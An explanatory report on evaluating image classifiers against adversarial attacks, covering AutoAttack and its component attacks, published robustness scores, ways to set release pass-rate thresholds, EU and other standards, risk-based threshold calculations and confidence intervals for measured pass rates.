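Cross-entropy depends on the model's probabilities, which depend on the size of its raw scores. Suppose a model gives three labels scores of 5, 3 and 1. The first label has a probability of about 0.87, and the gradient is informative. If every score is multiplied by 100, the model still gives the same answers on every input, but the first label's probability is so close to 1 that the others round to zero in standard single precision. The gradient is then zero too, so PGD has no direction to follow.

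The DLR loss divides by a difference between scores:

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{w - z_y}{s_1 - s_3},$$

where $z_y$ is the correct label's score, $w$ is the highest score of any wrong label, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the model is right and becomes positive once a wrong label wins. In the example it is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, before and after the multiplication by 100. The margin loss doesn't saturate as cross-entropy does, but its size still changes with the scale of the scores. Across the models that Croce and Hein tested, it was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

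One of their CIFAR-10 models shows how much this can matter. It classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered that only to 79.67%, which looks like near-perfect resistance, but Auto-PGD with a targeted form of DLR lowered it to 41.16%. Ordinary PGD with cross-entropy became far more effective when they divided the model's scores by a constant.

The DLR formula uses the third-highest score, so it does not work for a model with two labels, such as a spam filter. The targeted form requires at least four labels. The margin loss is the obvious substitute.

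### FAB and Square Attack

FAB (fast adaptive boundary) also searches for the smallest successful change, but does so by moving towards the decision boundary, the surface on which two labels have equal scores. At each step, it treats the boundary as flat near the current point and moves towards the nearest point on it. For a linear model, one calculation is enough. In the earlier example, with 100 inputs, weights of ±0.1 and a clean score of +0.5, moving every input by *d* in the worst direction lowers the score by 10*d*, so the boundary is 0.05 away, half the budget FGSM used.

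FAB uses gradients of the raw scores, which do not vanish when the probabilities saturate. But the adversarial examples it finds lie on the decision boundary or just past it, so it is a poor choice for a model with a random component, where a slight variation in the output can restore the right answer. Croce and Hein left it out of three of their nine tests on such models, and in the other six it was far weaker than Auto-PGD.

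Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It changes a square patch of the image at random, looks at the model's output scores, keeps the change if it helped, and tries again with patches that shrink over time. It's therefore a black-box attack, though it needs the scores and not just the final label. (Attacks on live systems raise further problems, including limits on the number of queries.)

Square Attack's value is clearest on the k-winners-take-all defence, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and makes the model's output jump abruptly as the input changes. The published accuracy under attack was 52.4%. FAB didn't fool the model on any image it had originally classified correctly. Accuracy was 32.34% under targeted Auto-PGD and 20.44% under Square Attack. With more queries and ten restarts, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

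Random search can help on ordinary adversarially trained models too. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.56% with 5,000 queries, while each version of Auto-PGD reduced it to 90.57%. The far longer PGD attack by Gowal and colleagues reduced it only slightly further than Square Attack, to 88.21%.

### AutoAttack and the worst case for each input

AutoAttack combines these methods with fixed settings, so the tester has nothing to tune:

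| Component | Wrong labels it aims for | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | Any | 100 iterations, no restarts |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR loss | 9, one at a time | 100 iterations each |
| FAB, targeted | 9, one at a time | 100 iterations each |
| Square Attack | Any | 5,000 queries |

On CIFAR-10, the nine target labels include every wrong label, but on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, they are only the nine wrong labels with the highest scores on the original image. Targeting made Auto-PGD with DLR stronger on 35 of 36 models for datasets other than MNIST, by as much as 12.48 points, even though the untargeted version had five restarts.

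A suite's result depends on how the tester combines the attacks. Suppose attack A fools a model on inputs 1–30 of 100, and attack B fools it on inputs 21–50. Each attack alone gives a pass rate of 70%, and so does their average, but an attacker who can use both fools the model on inputs 1–50, so the combined pass rate is 50%. The tester can't calculate this from the two separate scores, which are consistent with any combined rate from 40% (no inputs in common) to 70% (the same 30 inputs). The tester therefore has to record each attack's result on each input.

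AutoAttack does this. The table gives five of Croce and Hein's results, as the percentage of test images the model still classifies correctly. Bilateral adversarial training is adversarial training that also alters the labels. The model in the last row was trained with a replacement for the usual softmax cross-entropy loss and without adversarial training.

| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
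|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 | 58.6 |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Replacement training loss | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

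On the first model, the three gradient-based attacks agree to within half a point, and combining all four attacks adds little. On the last model, a tester who ran only Auto-PGD with cross-entropy would report a pass rate of 89.48% when the true rate is zero. Targeted DLR is the most dependable single attack here, but it also overstates the pass rate of k-winners-take-all by almost 14 points.

The same rule applies to a custom suite. Gonçalves and colleagues report a per-input worst case over FGSM, two lengths of PGD and their version of C&W. For a CIFAR-10 network with the FTA2C add-on, the strongest single attack left 51.07% accuracy, the four together left 49.73%, and AutoAttack left 48.10%. They also include the model's answer on the unaltered image in the worst case. This step is easy to forget, but without it an attack that turns a wrong answer into a right one would raise the score.

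On a model with informative gradients, FAB and Square Attack may add nothing to Auto-PGD. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a study of low-compute adversarial training, the full suite found no failures beyond those found by the two Auto-PGD runs. The extra attacks are still worth running because a large gap between their results and Auto-PGD's is a sign that the gradients may be misleading.

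### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. Of the 49 models without a random component, 48 scored below their published figure, 13 of them by more than 10 points and 8 of those by more than 30. The exception scored 52.84% against a published 52.81%, which its developers had obtained using 200-step PGD with 180 restarts, a test that takes far more computation. (The paper's introduction reports two exceptions for AutoAttack and one for AutoAttack+, a version that takes slightly more computation, but the detailed results for AutoAttack show only this one.) All nine results for models with a random component also fell, seven of them by more than 10 points.

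These corrections would have changed release decisions based on a 50% threshold. Of the study's 25 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, 14 meet that threshold by their published figures, but only 5 do under AutoAttack. The model with the highest published figure, 68.7%, dropped to 36.45%, below the 44.04% of the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained two years earlier.

Some of the published figures came from subsets of the test images, so sampling may explain a small part of the difference, but it can't explain drops of 30 points. The evaluations also weren't careless by the standards of the time. Croce and Hein note that even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines could get the test wrong, and they blame the lack of a procedure that works without tuning for each new defence.

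AutoAttack's developers recommend it as a minimum test, not as the ultimate attack. It can also overestimate a defence's robustness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (2024), an adaptive attack cut a defence's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 62% to 11%, although the defence had resisted several state-of-the-art attacks.

### Newer attacks and automated toolkits

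AutoAttack's components date from 2020 or earlier, and stronger attacks exist. *Auto-ART* cites one in its literature review, Margin Decomposition, which reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack did on 16 of 20 defended models. It addresses cases where one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than the rest and pulls the search in a poor direction.

New kinds of network may need their own attacks. Spiking neural networks, whose units send discrete pulses, have no exact gradients, so attackers must approximate them. A 2026 conference paper, *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, improves these approximations and adds a version of PGD with an adaptive step size. Attack success rose substantially across the training methods and architectures tested, and the paper concludes that earlier tests had significantly overestimated the robustness of these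 networks.

*Auto-ART* is a toolkit with more than 50 attacks, but that count is a poor measure of how hard its test is. Some of the attacks tamper with training data or copy a model, so they are irrelevant to the pass rate, and ten variants of the same gradient search may all fail on the same inputs. Its screening step is more useful. Before running compute-heavy attacks, the toolkit checks for misleading gradients and computes a robustness index from the model's internal features, about 30 times faster than PGD. The index ranks models much as AutoAttack does, with a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81, so the two agree on the order of about nine pairs of models in ten. The underlying research validated the index only on convolutional networks. A team could use such an index to choose which candidate to test fully, but it can't show whether a model meets a threshold, because it isn't a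 pass rate.

The toolkit also runs attacks under several norms and reports a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness on leading models. A model trained to resist small changes to every pixel can be much weaker against large changes to a few. A worst-case score over several norms assumes an attacker with more options than the usual L-infinity attacker, so a tester should state that wider threat model and not compare the score with one from a single norm.

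For routine checks during development, a test that needs less compute than AutoAttack is often good enough. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that 40 steps of PGD with the margin loss tend to give scores about one point above AutoAttack's on conventional adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. The gap can be far larger on a model with an unfamiliar defence, so this test shouldn't be the basis for a release decision.

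### The best scores so far

RobustBench, the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. The maintainers' web page, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, lists a paper's own figure where that is slightly lower than AutoAttack's. This is the right way round, since the lower of two measured pass rates is always closer to the truth. *VanillaBench* gives the state of the leaderboard in mid-2026:

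| Dataset and budget | Models | Average pass rate | Highest pass rate | Clean accuracy of the top model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 32.12% | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% | 62.12% | 78.80% |

The best CIFAR-10 model therefore passes a 75% threshold by 0.28 points. (A chart caption in *VanillaBench* gives the CIFAR-10 range as 27–64%, but the upper end is wrong.) All four top models use MeanSparse, which is applied after adversarial training and suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals.

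The highest CIFAR-10 score at 8/255 has risen steadily but slowly, from 59.53% in Croce and Hein's study to 65.87% on the leaderboard in late 2020 and 71.07% in 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% with a model trained on 300 million synthetic images. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reached 74.97% with a different architecture, just short of the top score. The leaderboard is incomplete and has no entry newer than 2024. On ImageNet, researchers have reported scores well above 62% with much larger models trained on web-scale data.

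If a model seems to pass a threshold far above the best known score at that ε, the test is probably flawed. For example, if a team requires 85% accuracy under attack at 8/255 on a task as hard as CIFAR-10 and a model seems to pass, the most likely explanations are a weak attack, a smaller effective budget, or a denominator that leaves out the images the model misclassified before the attack. The model may have set a record, but the team should rule out the other explanations first. The best known score also varies with the task. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, one model in Croce and Hein's study kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, so a team needs to look up scores for the dataset and budget closest to its own.

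Even a perfect model may score below 100% under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data, fitted curves to the results, and estimated that accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would level off near 90%. Reaching that level with 2024 methods would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. They also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that humans would score about 90% on the full attacked test set too. The attack had changed about a tenth of the images so much that the original label no longer fitted. For example, people no longer saw a horse in an image labelled "horse".

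The human study was small, so the 90% figure is rough. But it conflicts with the assumption behind RobustBench's budget that a change of 8/255 never alters an image's true label. If the figure is about right, a model that agreed with people on every attacked image would still fail a 95% threshold.

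## How are pass-rate thresholds set for models in production?

Developers use a pass-rate threshold to decide whether a model's test result is good enough for release. The main EU, US and international rules now in force do not require a specific score under FGSM or PGD, so the developer usually has to choose the score, the perturbation budget and the form of the release rule.

### Forms of threshold

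The simplest threshold is a minimum pass rate, such as requiring the model to classify at least 45% of all test images correctly under a given attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. This limits the share of wrong answers under the attack, whatever their cause, but gives no information about performance at other budgets.

A threshold that limits how far accuracy may drop below clean accuracy measures only the damage the attack does, but a useless model can pass it. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" has 10% accuracy with or without an attack, so its drop is zero.

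A no-regression rule requires a new version to score at least as well as the one already in use. It helps when nobody knows what score is good enough, and it catches an update that accidentally undoes adversarial training. However, a new version can pass with the same weaknesses as the old one. If the rule also allows each release to score one point lower than the last, ten releases can lose ten points without a single failed test. Comparing every release with one fixed reference version prevents that drift. The team must also rerun the reference version whenever it changes the attacks, because a score from an older, weaker suite isn't comparable.

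A new model can pass more inputs than the old one and still fail some that the old one passed. If the old model passes 480 of 1,000 inputs and the new one passes 500, the new one may have gained 80 passes and lost 60.

The most informative threshold is a curve that sets a minimum pass rate at each of several attack budgets. Packt's *Evaluating and certifying adversarial robustness*, a textbook chapter, compares two classifiers across a range of FGSM strengths to find the level at which performance falls below what is acceptable. The HEART Library documentation recommends the same approach for "attack effort" in general, which can mean the size of the change or the number of queries to the model. A curve shows any sharp drop beyond the training budget, but it takes more computation unless the attack searches for the smallest successful change.

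The four forms of threshold can give different results for the same models. In this invented example, the model in use has 88% clean accuracy and a 48% pass rate at 8/255.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94% | 70% | 60% |
| Pass rate at 4/255 | 70% | 62% | 50% |
| Pass rate at 8/255 | 50% | 47% | 40% |
| Pass rate at 16/255 | 2% | 25% | 22% |
| Floor: 45% at 8/255 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
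| Cap: fall of 35 points at 8/255 | Fail (44) | Pass (23) | Pass (20) |
| No regression: 48% at 8/255 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Curve: 60%, 45% and 15% at the three budgets | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Candidate A has the best score at 8/255 but fails the curve because its accuracy drops sharply at 16/255. It also fails the cap because its clean accuracy is high, which is a bad reason to reject a model. If A's clean accuracy were ten points lower, its accuracy would fall by only 34 points under attack and it would pass the cap. Candidate B meets the floor, the cap and the curve even though its clean accuracy is 18 points lower than that of the model it would replace. (Its one-point regression could be chance, depending on the number of test images.) A decent rule therefore needs a floor on clean accuracy as well as floors at several budgets, and the cap adds little once those are in place.

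### A default from a software library

A developer who doesn't want to choose can accept a library's default settings. The source code of aprender-core's *Adversarial Robustness Testing*, a module in a machine-learning library for the Rust programming language, contains one such set. Version 0.39.0 applies a cap on the fall in accuracy to three checks:

| Check | Default setting | Largest permitted fall |
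|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε = 0.1 | 5 points |
| PGD | ε = 0.03, 10 steps of 0.01 | 5 points |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | Standard deviation 0.05 | 5 points |

A comment in the code describes the limit as "5% max drop", but the code subtracts one accuracy from the other, so the limit is in percentage points.

The budget, ε, limits how much an attack may change each value in an image. On a 0-to-1 scale, it is 0.1 for FGSM (25.5 brightness levels) and 0.03 for PGD (about 7.7 levels). PGD normally searches better, but FGSM's budget here is more than three times as large. If a model loses 12 points under FGSM and 6 under PGD, a team can't tell how much of the difference comes from the budget and how much from the search. To compare the attacks, it has to run both at the same ε. The code nevertheless grades a PGD failure as critical and an FGSM failure as a warning, and its message attributes the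 PGD failure to the attack's strength.

A single five-point default for every dataset will also be trivial for some teams to meet and out of reach for others. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues lost only 3.2 points under FGSM at ε = 0.3, three times the default budget. On CIFAR-10, the top model on RobustBench loses 18.3 points under AutoAttack at 8/255, which is almost the same as the default budget for PGD.

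The PGD code is basic. It starts from the original input, runs once without restarts, returns the last point and doesn't clip values to the valid range. It also treats a zero gradient as positive, so if all of a model's gradients are zero, the attack only raises every input value by ε, which slightly brightens an image.

The built-in checks never run a model. Their functions are labeled "mock" and return fixed numbers: accuracy falls from 95% to 92% under FGSM, to 88% under PGD and to 93% under noise. With the default cap on the accuracy drop, every user's model passes the FGSM and noise checks and fails the PGD check. Changing ε doesn't affect the results, but raising the cap to 8 points makes every model pass all three checks. A user has to connect the attack code to a real model and measure the accuracies before the threshold means anything.

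A team can check for this kind of fault by running its release test on a model that should fail. A CIFAR-10 network with no protection should score close to zero under PGD at 8/255. If it passes, or gets the same score as the model the team wants to release, something is wrong with the test.

### Choosing ε for a product

Researchers use perturbation budgets of 8/255 and 4/255 so that models can be compared, and these values don't describe any particular attacker. For a product, the perturbation budget (ε) should be based on how much an attacker can change an input without defeating their own purpose.

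If human moderators at an online marketplace see the same uploaded photographs as the model, an attacker has to avoid their notice. The team can show people images altered at increasing values of ε, record when they start to notice the changes, and set ε for the test a little above that point. If no person looks at the photographs, the attacker can upload an image with obvious noise, and a test at ε = 8/255 covers only a small part of what they can do.

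A single ε makes no sense for some products. A fraudster can choose the amount and timing of a payment but can't easily change the age of the account. A fraud model therefore needs a separate limit for each field, with a limit of zero for fields the attacker doesn't control.

*prEN 18282* (2026), a draft European standard from CEN-CENELEC on the cybersecurity of AI systems, defines an adversarial example as an input with a small change that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. It defines "model evasion" more broadly, as any attack that alters correct behaviour on specific inputs, with no limit on the size of the change. FGSM and PGD at a fixed ε test for adversarial examples and leave most model evasion untested.

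An attacker may also have little reason to compute gradients if an easier method works. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, point out that malware authors can get past antivirus software with ready-made "packing" tools that scramble a file's contents. They also discuss a printed patch that hides a person from face recognition when worn on a hat. The patch is so conspicuous that it might draw the attention the wearer wants to avoid.

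The team should fix ε before it sees any scores. As ε shrinks towards zero, the pass rate rises towards clean accuracy, so a team that chooses ε afterwards can make almost any accurate model pass. The team can then compare its intended threshold with the best published scores at a similar ε to see whether it is achievable. If it isn't, the team needs to protect the product in some other way, because lowering ε in the test would raise the pass rate without making the model more robust.

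### What organisations publish

Organisations publish their test methods more readily than their pass marks, and published FGSM or PGD release thresholds from named companies are hard to find. For example, the documentation for the HEART Library, which IBM developed for a US Department of Defense testing programme, covers which metrics to compute for image classifiers and object detectors before and during an attack, but gives no guidance on how large a loss of performance is acceptable.

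One reason may be that few companies have had anyone working on the problem. Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies in 11 industries, in which only 6 companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models. AI security teams have grown since then, so the survey is weak evidence about practice in 2026.

### What the rules require

The closest thing to a legal pass-rate threshold is Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring or in medical devices. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires these systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Where appropriate, they must also be protected against inputs designed to make the model err, and the article mentions adversarial examples by name. Providers must declare their accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions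 for use, but the article sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't specify an attack, a budget or a pass rate. It leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods that the Commission is supposed to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and tries to connect their legal terms to those used in machine-learning research.

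As of December 2026, Article 15 doesn't yet apply. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The regulation cites delays to standards and national authorities. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

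Technical standards could provide the missing pass-rate threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, and the Commission then checks it against the Act. Once a reference to the standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to conform to the requirements it covers.

Only one standard written for the EU AI Act, EN 18286, has got as far as legal effect. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first in support of the Act, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. But the standard covers quality management, meaning how an organisation runs its processes, not how well a model resists attack.

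The most important draft standard here is prEN 18282, which CEN-CENELEC sent out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. It is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a protective measure is adequate, and has clauses on choosing relevant attacks, on assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and on acceptance criteria. The acceptance clause is less than a page long, which leaves little room for separate limits for face recognition, hiring software and everything else the Act covers. The introduction describes an approach proportionate to the risk, lets providers substitute other measures if they can justify them, and disclaims any guarantee against all possible attacks. It contains no pass rate, and a universal one would fit badly with that approach, though the text can still change.

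Work on accuracy is further behind. The project page for the *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards body, lists 4 August 2026 as the start date for the accuracy part.

Outside the EU framework, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks and defences but sets no pass mark. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists the ISO/IEC 24029 series as published. The series describes methods for assessing neural networks' robustness, including mathematical proof, but leaves users to set the target. A developer who wants to show compliance with any of these documents therefore has to choose a threshold and justify it.

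### Where rules do give numbers

Rules for biometric sensors show that numeric limits are possible. A phone's fingerprint or face sensor can be fooled by a fake, such as a silicone finger or a printed photograph. Google's compatibility rules for Android 11 (2020) allow at most 7% of attempts with fakes to succeed for the most trusted class of sensor, and at most 20% for the class below. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group for passwordless login, also sets a numeric limit on accepted fakes when it certifies biometric sensors.

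China set numeric thresholds for generative AI in TC260-003 (2024), a technical document that later became the basis for a national standard. It requires providers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and to draw at least 1,000 of them at random. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and at most 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit works like a floor on clean accuracy, since without it a model could pass the refusal test by refusing everything.

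In both fields, the regulator could fix most of the threat model before choosing a threshold. A phone sensor has one task, and the error that matters is letting in the wrong person. A laboratory can test every phone with the same standard set of fakes. The Chinese test fixes the categories of harmful content and the sample size, and people judge the answers. But FGSM and PGD apply to any model with usable gradients, from X-ray classifiers to spam filters, and the meaning of ε changes with each one. A narrower rule, such as one for licence-plate readers at a single image size, could set a threshold in the same way.

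These thresholds are still based on fixed test suites. A phone that rejects 93% of a laboratory's fakes may accept every attempt that uses a new kind of mask, and a chatbot that answers 90% of the test questions acceptably may give an unacceptable answer when a user rephrases one of the others.

### Deriving a threshold from risk

Without an official number, a team can work backwards from the loss it is willing to accept. Let *N* be the number of attacks a year, *c* the cost of each success, *L* the largest tolerable yearly loss, and *r* the share of attacks that the model withstands. The expected loss is *N* × *c* × (1 − *r*), and keeping it at or below *L* requires

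$$r \ge 1 - \frac{L}{N c}.$$

Suppose an insurer uses a model to detect faked damage in claim photographs. It receives 100,000 claims a year and expects 1% of them to contain a fake altered to fool the model. Each fake that gets through costs $2,000, and the insurer can tolerate a loss of $500,000 a year. If all 1,000 attacks succeeded, they would cost $2 million, so the model has to catch at least 75% of them.

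The 75% pass rate is measured only on attacked fakes. A test on all photographs would also count genuine ones that an attack makes look fake, which is not a result a fraudster wants. Other controls can lower the required pass rate. If a human reviewer catches half of the fakes that the model misses, the same tolerable loss requires a pass rate of only 50%.

The threshold depends heavily on the attack frequency, which the insurer has only guessed:

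| Share of claims under attack | Attacks a year | Loss if all succeed | Required pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | $200,000 | None |
| 1% | 1,000 | $2 million | 75% |
| 10% | 10,000 | $20 million | 97.5% |

The insurer needs no adversarial test if the true frequency is ten times lower than the guess, but needs a score far above the best published results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 if it is ten times higher. Few companies know this frequency to within a factor of ten. It can also change, because a model attracts more attempts once people learn that it is easy to fool.

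Raff and colleagues suggest random audits as a partial answer. Experts relabel a random sample of the model's inputs and use the results to estimate an upper bound on the share that are attacks. The insurer can tolerate the losses if attacks make up no more than 0.25% of claims, even if every attack succeeds. If careful checks of about 1,200 random claims found no attacks, the insurer could be 95% confident that the share was below 0.25%. But an expert who sees that the model was wrong can't always tell whether someone caused the error on purpose. The bound also applies only to last year's claims, so it doesn't rule out attacks that begin later.

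The success rate in the formula is uncertain too. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with partial knowledge of the model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. If the insurer's attackers succeeded only a third as often as a white-box test suggests, the threshold for that test could drop from 75% to about 25%. Relying on the lower threshold would be risky, because it would no longer be justified if an attacker got a copy of the model.

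### Who needs a threshold at all?

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies have no immediate need for robust models. They compare an ordinary model that fails under every attack with a robust one that is slightly less accurate but makes no additional errors under attack. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy that the robust model gives up. If every error costs the same, the two models break even when

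$$z = A p.$$

If the standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacked, the robust model is worth having only if its accuracy stays above 94.05%, a loss of less than 0.95 points.

Real robust models fail under many attacks, so attacks must make up a larger share of inputs before these models break even. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training raised accuracy under 20-step PGD by 42.3 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 7.9 points. The protected network therefore makes fewer errors overall than the ordinary one only if attackers supply more than about 16% of all inputs, and very few products face a share close to that.

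Two things can reverse this conclusion. One is that errors under attack may cost far more than ordinary ones, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. A bank can often recover a loan that it approved by mistake, but not one that a fraudster has moved abroad. If an error under attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even share for the same two networks drops from 16% to about 0.2%. The other is progress in training. Against the same ordinary network, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench breaks even at about 2% with equal costs. (A more accurate ordinary network would raise that figure again.)

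The remaining objection is the amount of computation robust training needs. Raff and colleagues estimate that it takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much as ordinary training. That looks too high for the basic method, because seven-step PGD training needs about eight gradient calculations per batch where ordinary training needs one. A multiplier in the hundreds would also require a much larger model or dataset.

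They advise most companies to reduce the number of attacks by other means, such as requiring a payment card at sign-up, accepting only registered devices or retraining often enough that old attacks stop working. In one of their cases, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face-recognition check at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million through fraudulent invoices. A more robust face model might have helped, but in-person registration and a cryptographic key would have made face recognition unnecessary.

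They make an exception for governments and their suppliers, banks and other high-value targets, and companies whose models many other businesses build into their own products. Antivirus software is another clear case, because anyone can obtain the product and study its model. Researchers did this with Cylance and found strings of text that made malicious files look harmless.

Raff and colleagues based the ratings behind this advice on their judgement, not on measurements, and on the assumption that attacks on models remain harder than the alternatives. They expect this to change as companies close the easier routes, and recommend that every company include robustness in its long-term plan. A company that decides against a threshold today should therefore record the attack frequency and cost it assumed, and repeat the calculation when either changes.

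## How much can a measured pass rate say, given the size and choice of the sample?

A pass rate on 1,000 test images is an estimate of how the model will do on other images, so it has a margin of error. Standard formulas give that margin if the test images are a random sample of the images the model will receive. An attacker doesn't pick images at random, and testing more images doesn't correct for that.

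### The interval around a pass rate

Let $\hat p$ be the share of *n* test inputs that pass. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the team repeated the test on many fresh random samples, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 .$$

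If 950 of 1,000 inputs pass, the 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate runs from 93.5% to 96.2%, so the result doesn't clearly show whether the model meets a 95% threshold. The whole interval lies above 95% only with 964 or more passes, and below 95% only with 936 or fewer. If a model is accepted whenever its measured score is at least 95%, a model with a true pass rate of 94% will be accepted about one time in ten.

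Many reports use a simpler normal approximation, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. This interval has zero width when every input passes, which wrongly suggests certainty. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) found that nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson for pass/fail data.

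The margin of error matters even on large test sets. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench scores 75.28% on 10,000 test images, with a confidence interval of 74.4% to 76.1%. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar ones. The 75.28% is the result for those 10,000 images, but the interval matters for a release decision because the deployed model will process other images.

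The model's robustness could still be below the lower end of the interval, because the interval applies only to the attack that the team ran.

### When nothing fails

If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance that *n* independent inputs all pass is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 inputs with no failures, the failure rate could still be about 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the same bound for tests of language models. With no failures on 520 prompts, the rate could still be as high as 0.57%, and ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 prompts. If a model fails once in 1,000 prompts, a 520-prompt test will find no failures 59% of the time.

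A small sample is enough to show that a model meets a modest threshold. If 59 inputs are tested and none fail, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the pass rate under this attack is above 95%. If one input fails, the same conclusion requires 93 inputs in total.

Testers can easily overcount *n*. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run only one trial. By the same reasoning, 20 PGD restarts on one image count as one trial.

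### Telling 95% from 96%

To distinguish two models with true pass rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each tested on its own random sample, a team needs roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

inputs per model. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 95% and 96%, this comes to about 6,740 inputs per model. Comparing one model with a fixed threshold $p_0$ takes fewer, because the threshold has no sampling error:

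$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2 .$$

A model with a true rate of 96% needs about 3,500 inputs to show that it beats 95%.

Running both models on the same inputs usually greatly reduces the number of inputs needed, because only those on which the models disagree affect the comparison. If exactly one of the two models passes on a share *d* of inputs, the number needed is about $7.85\,(d-\Delta^2)/\Delta^2$, where Δ is the difference in pass rates. With *d* at 3% and Δ at 1 point, 2,350 shared inputs are enough. In the earlier example, the new model passes 500 of 1,000 inputs and the old model passes 480, with 80 inputs passed only by the new model and 60 only by the old. The paired interval for the improvement is −0.3 to +4.3 points. Treating the two scores as separate samples would widen it to −2.4 to +6.4.

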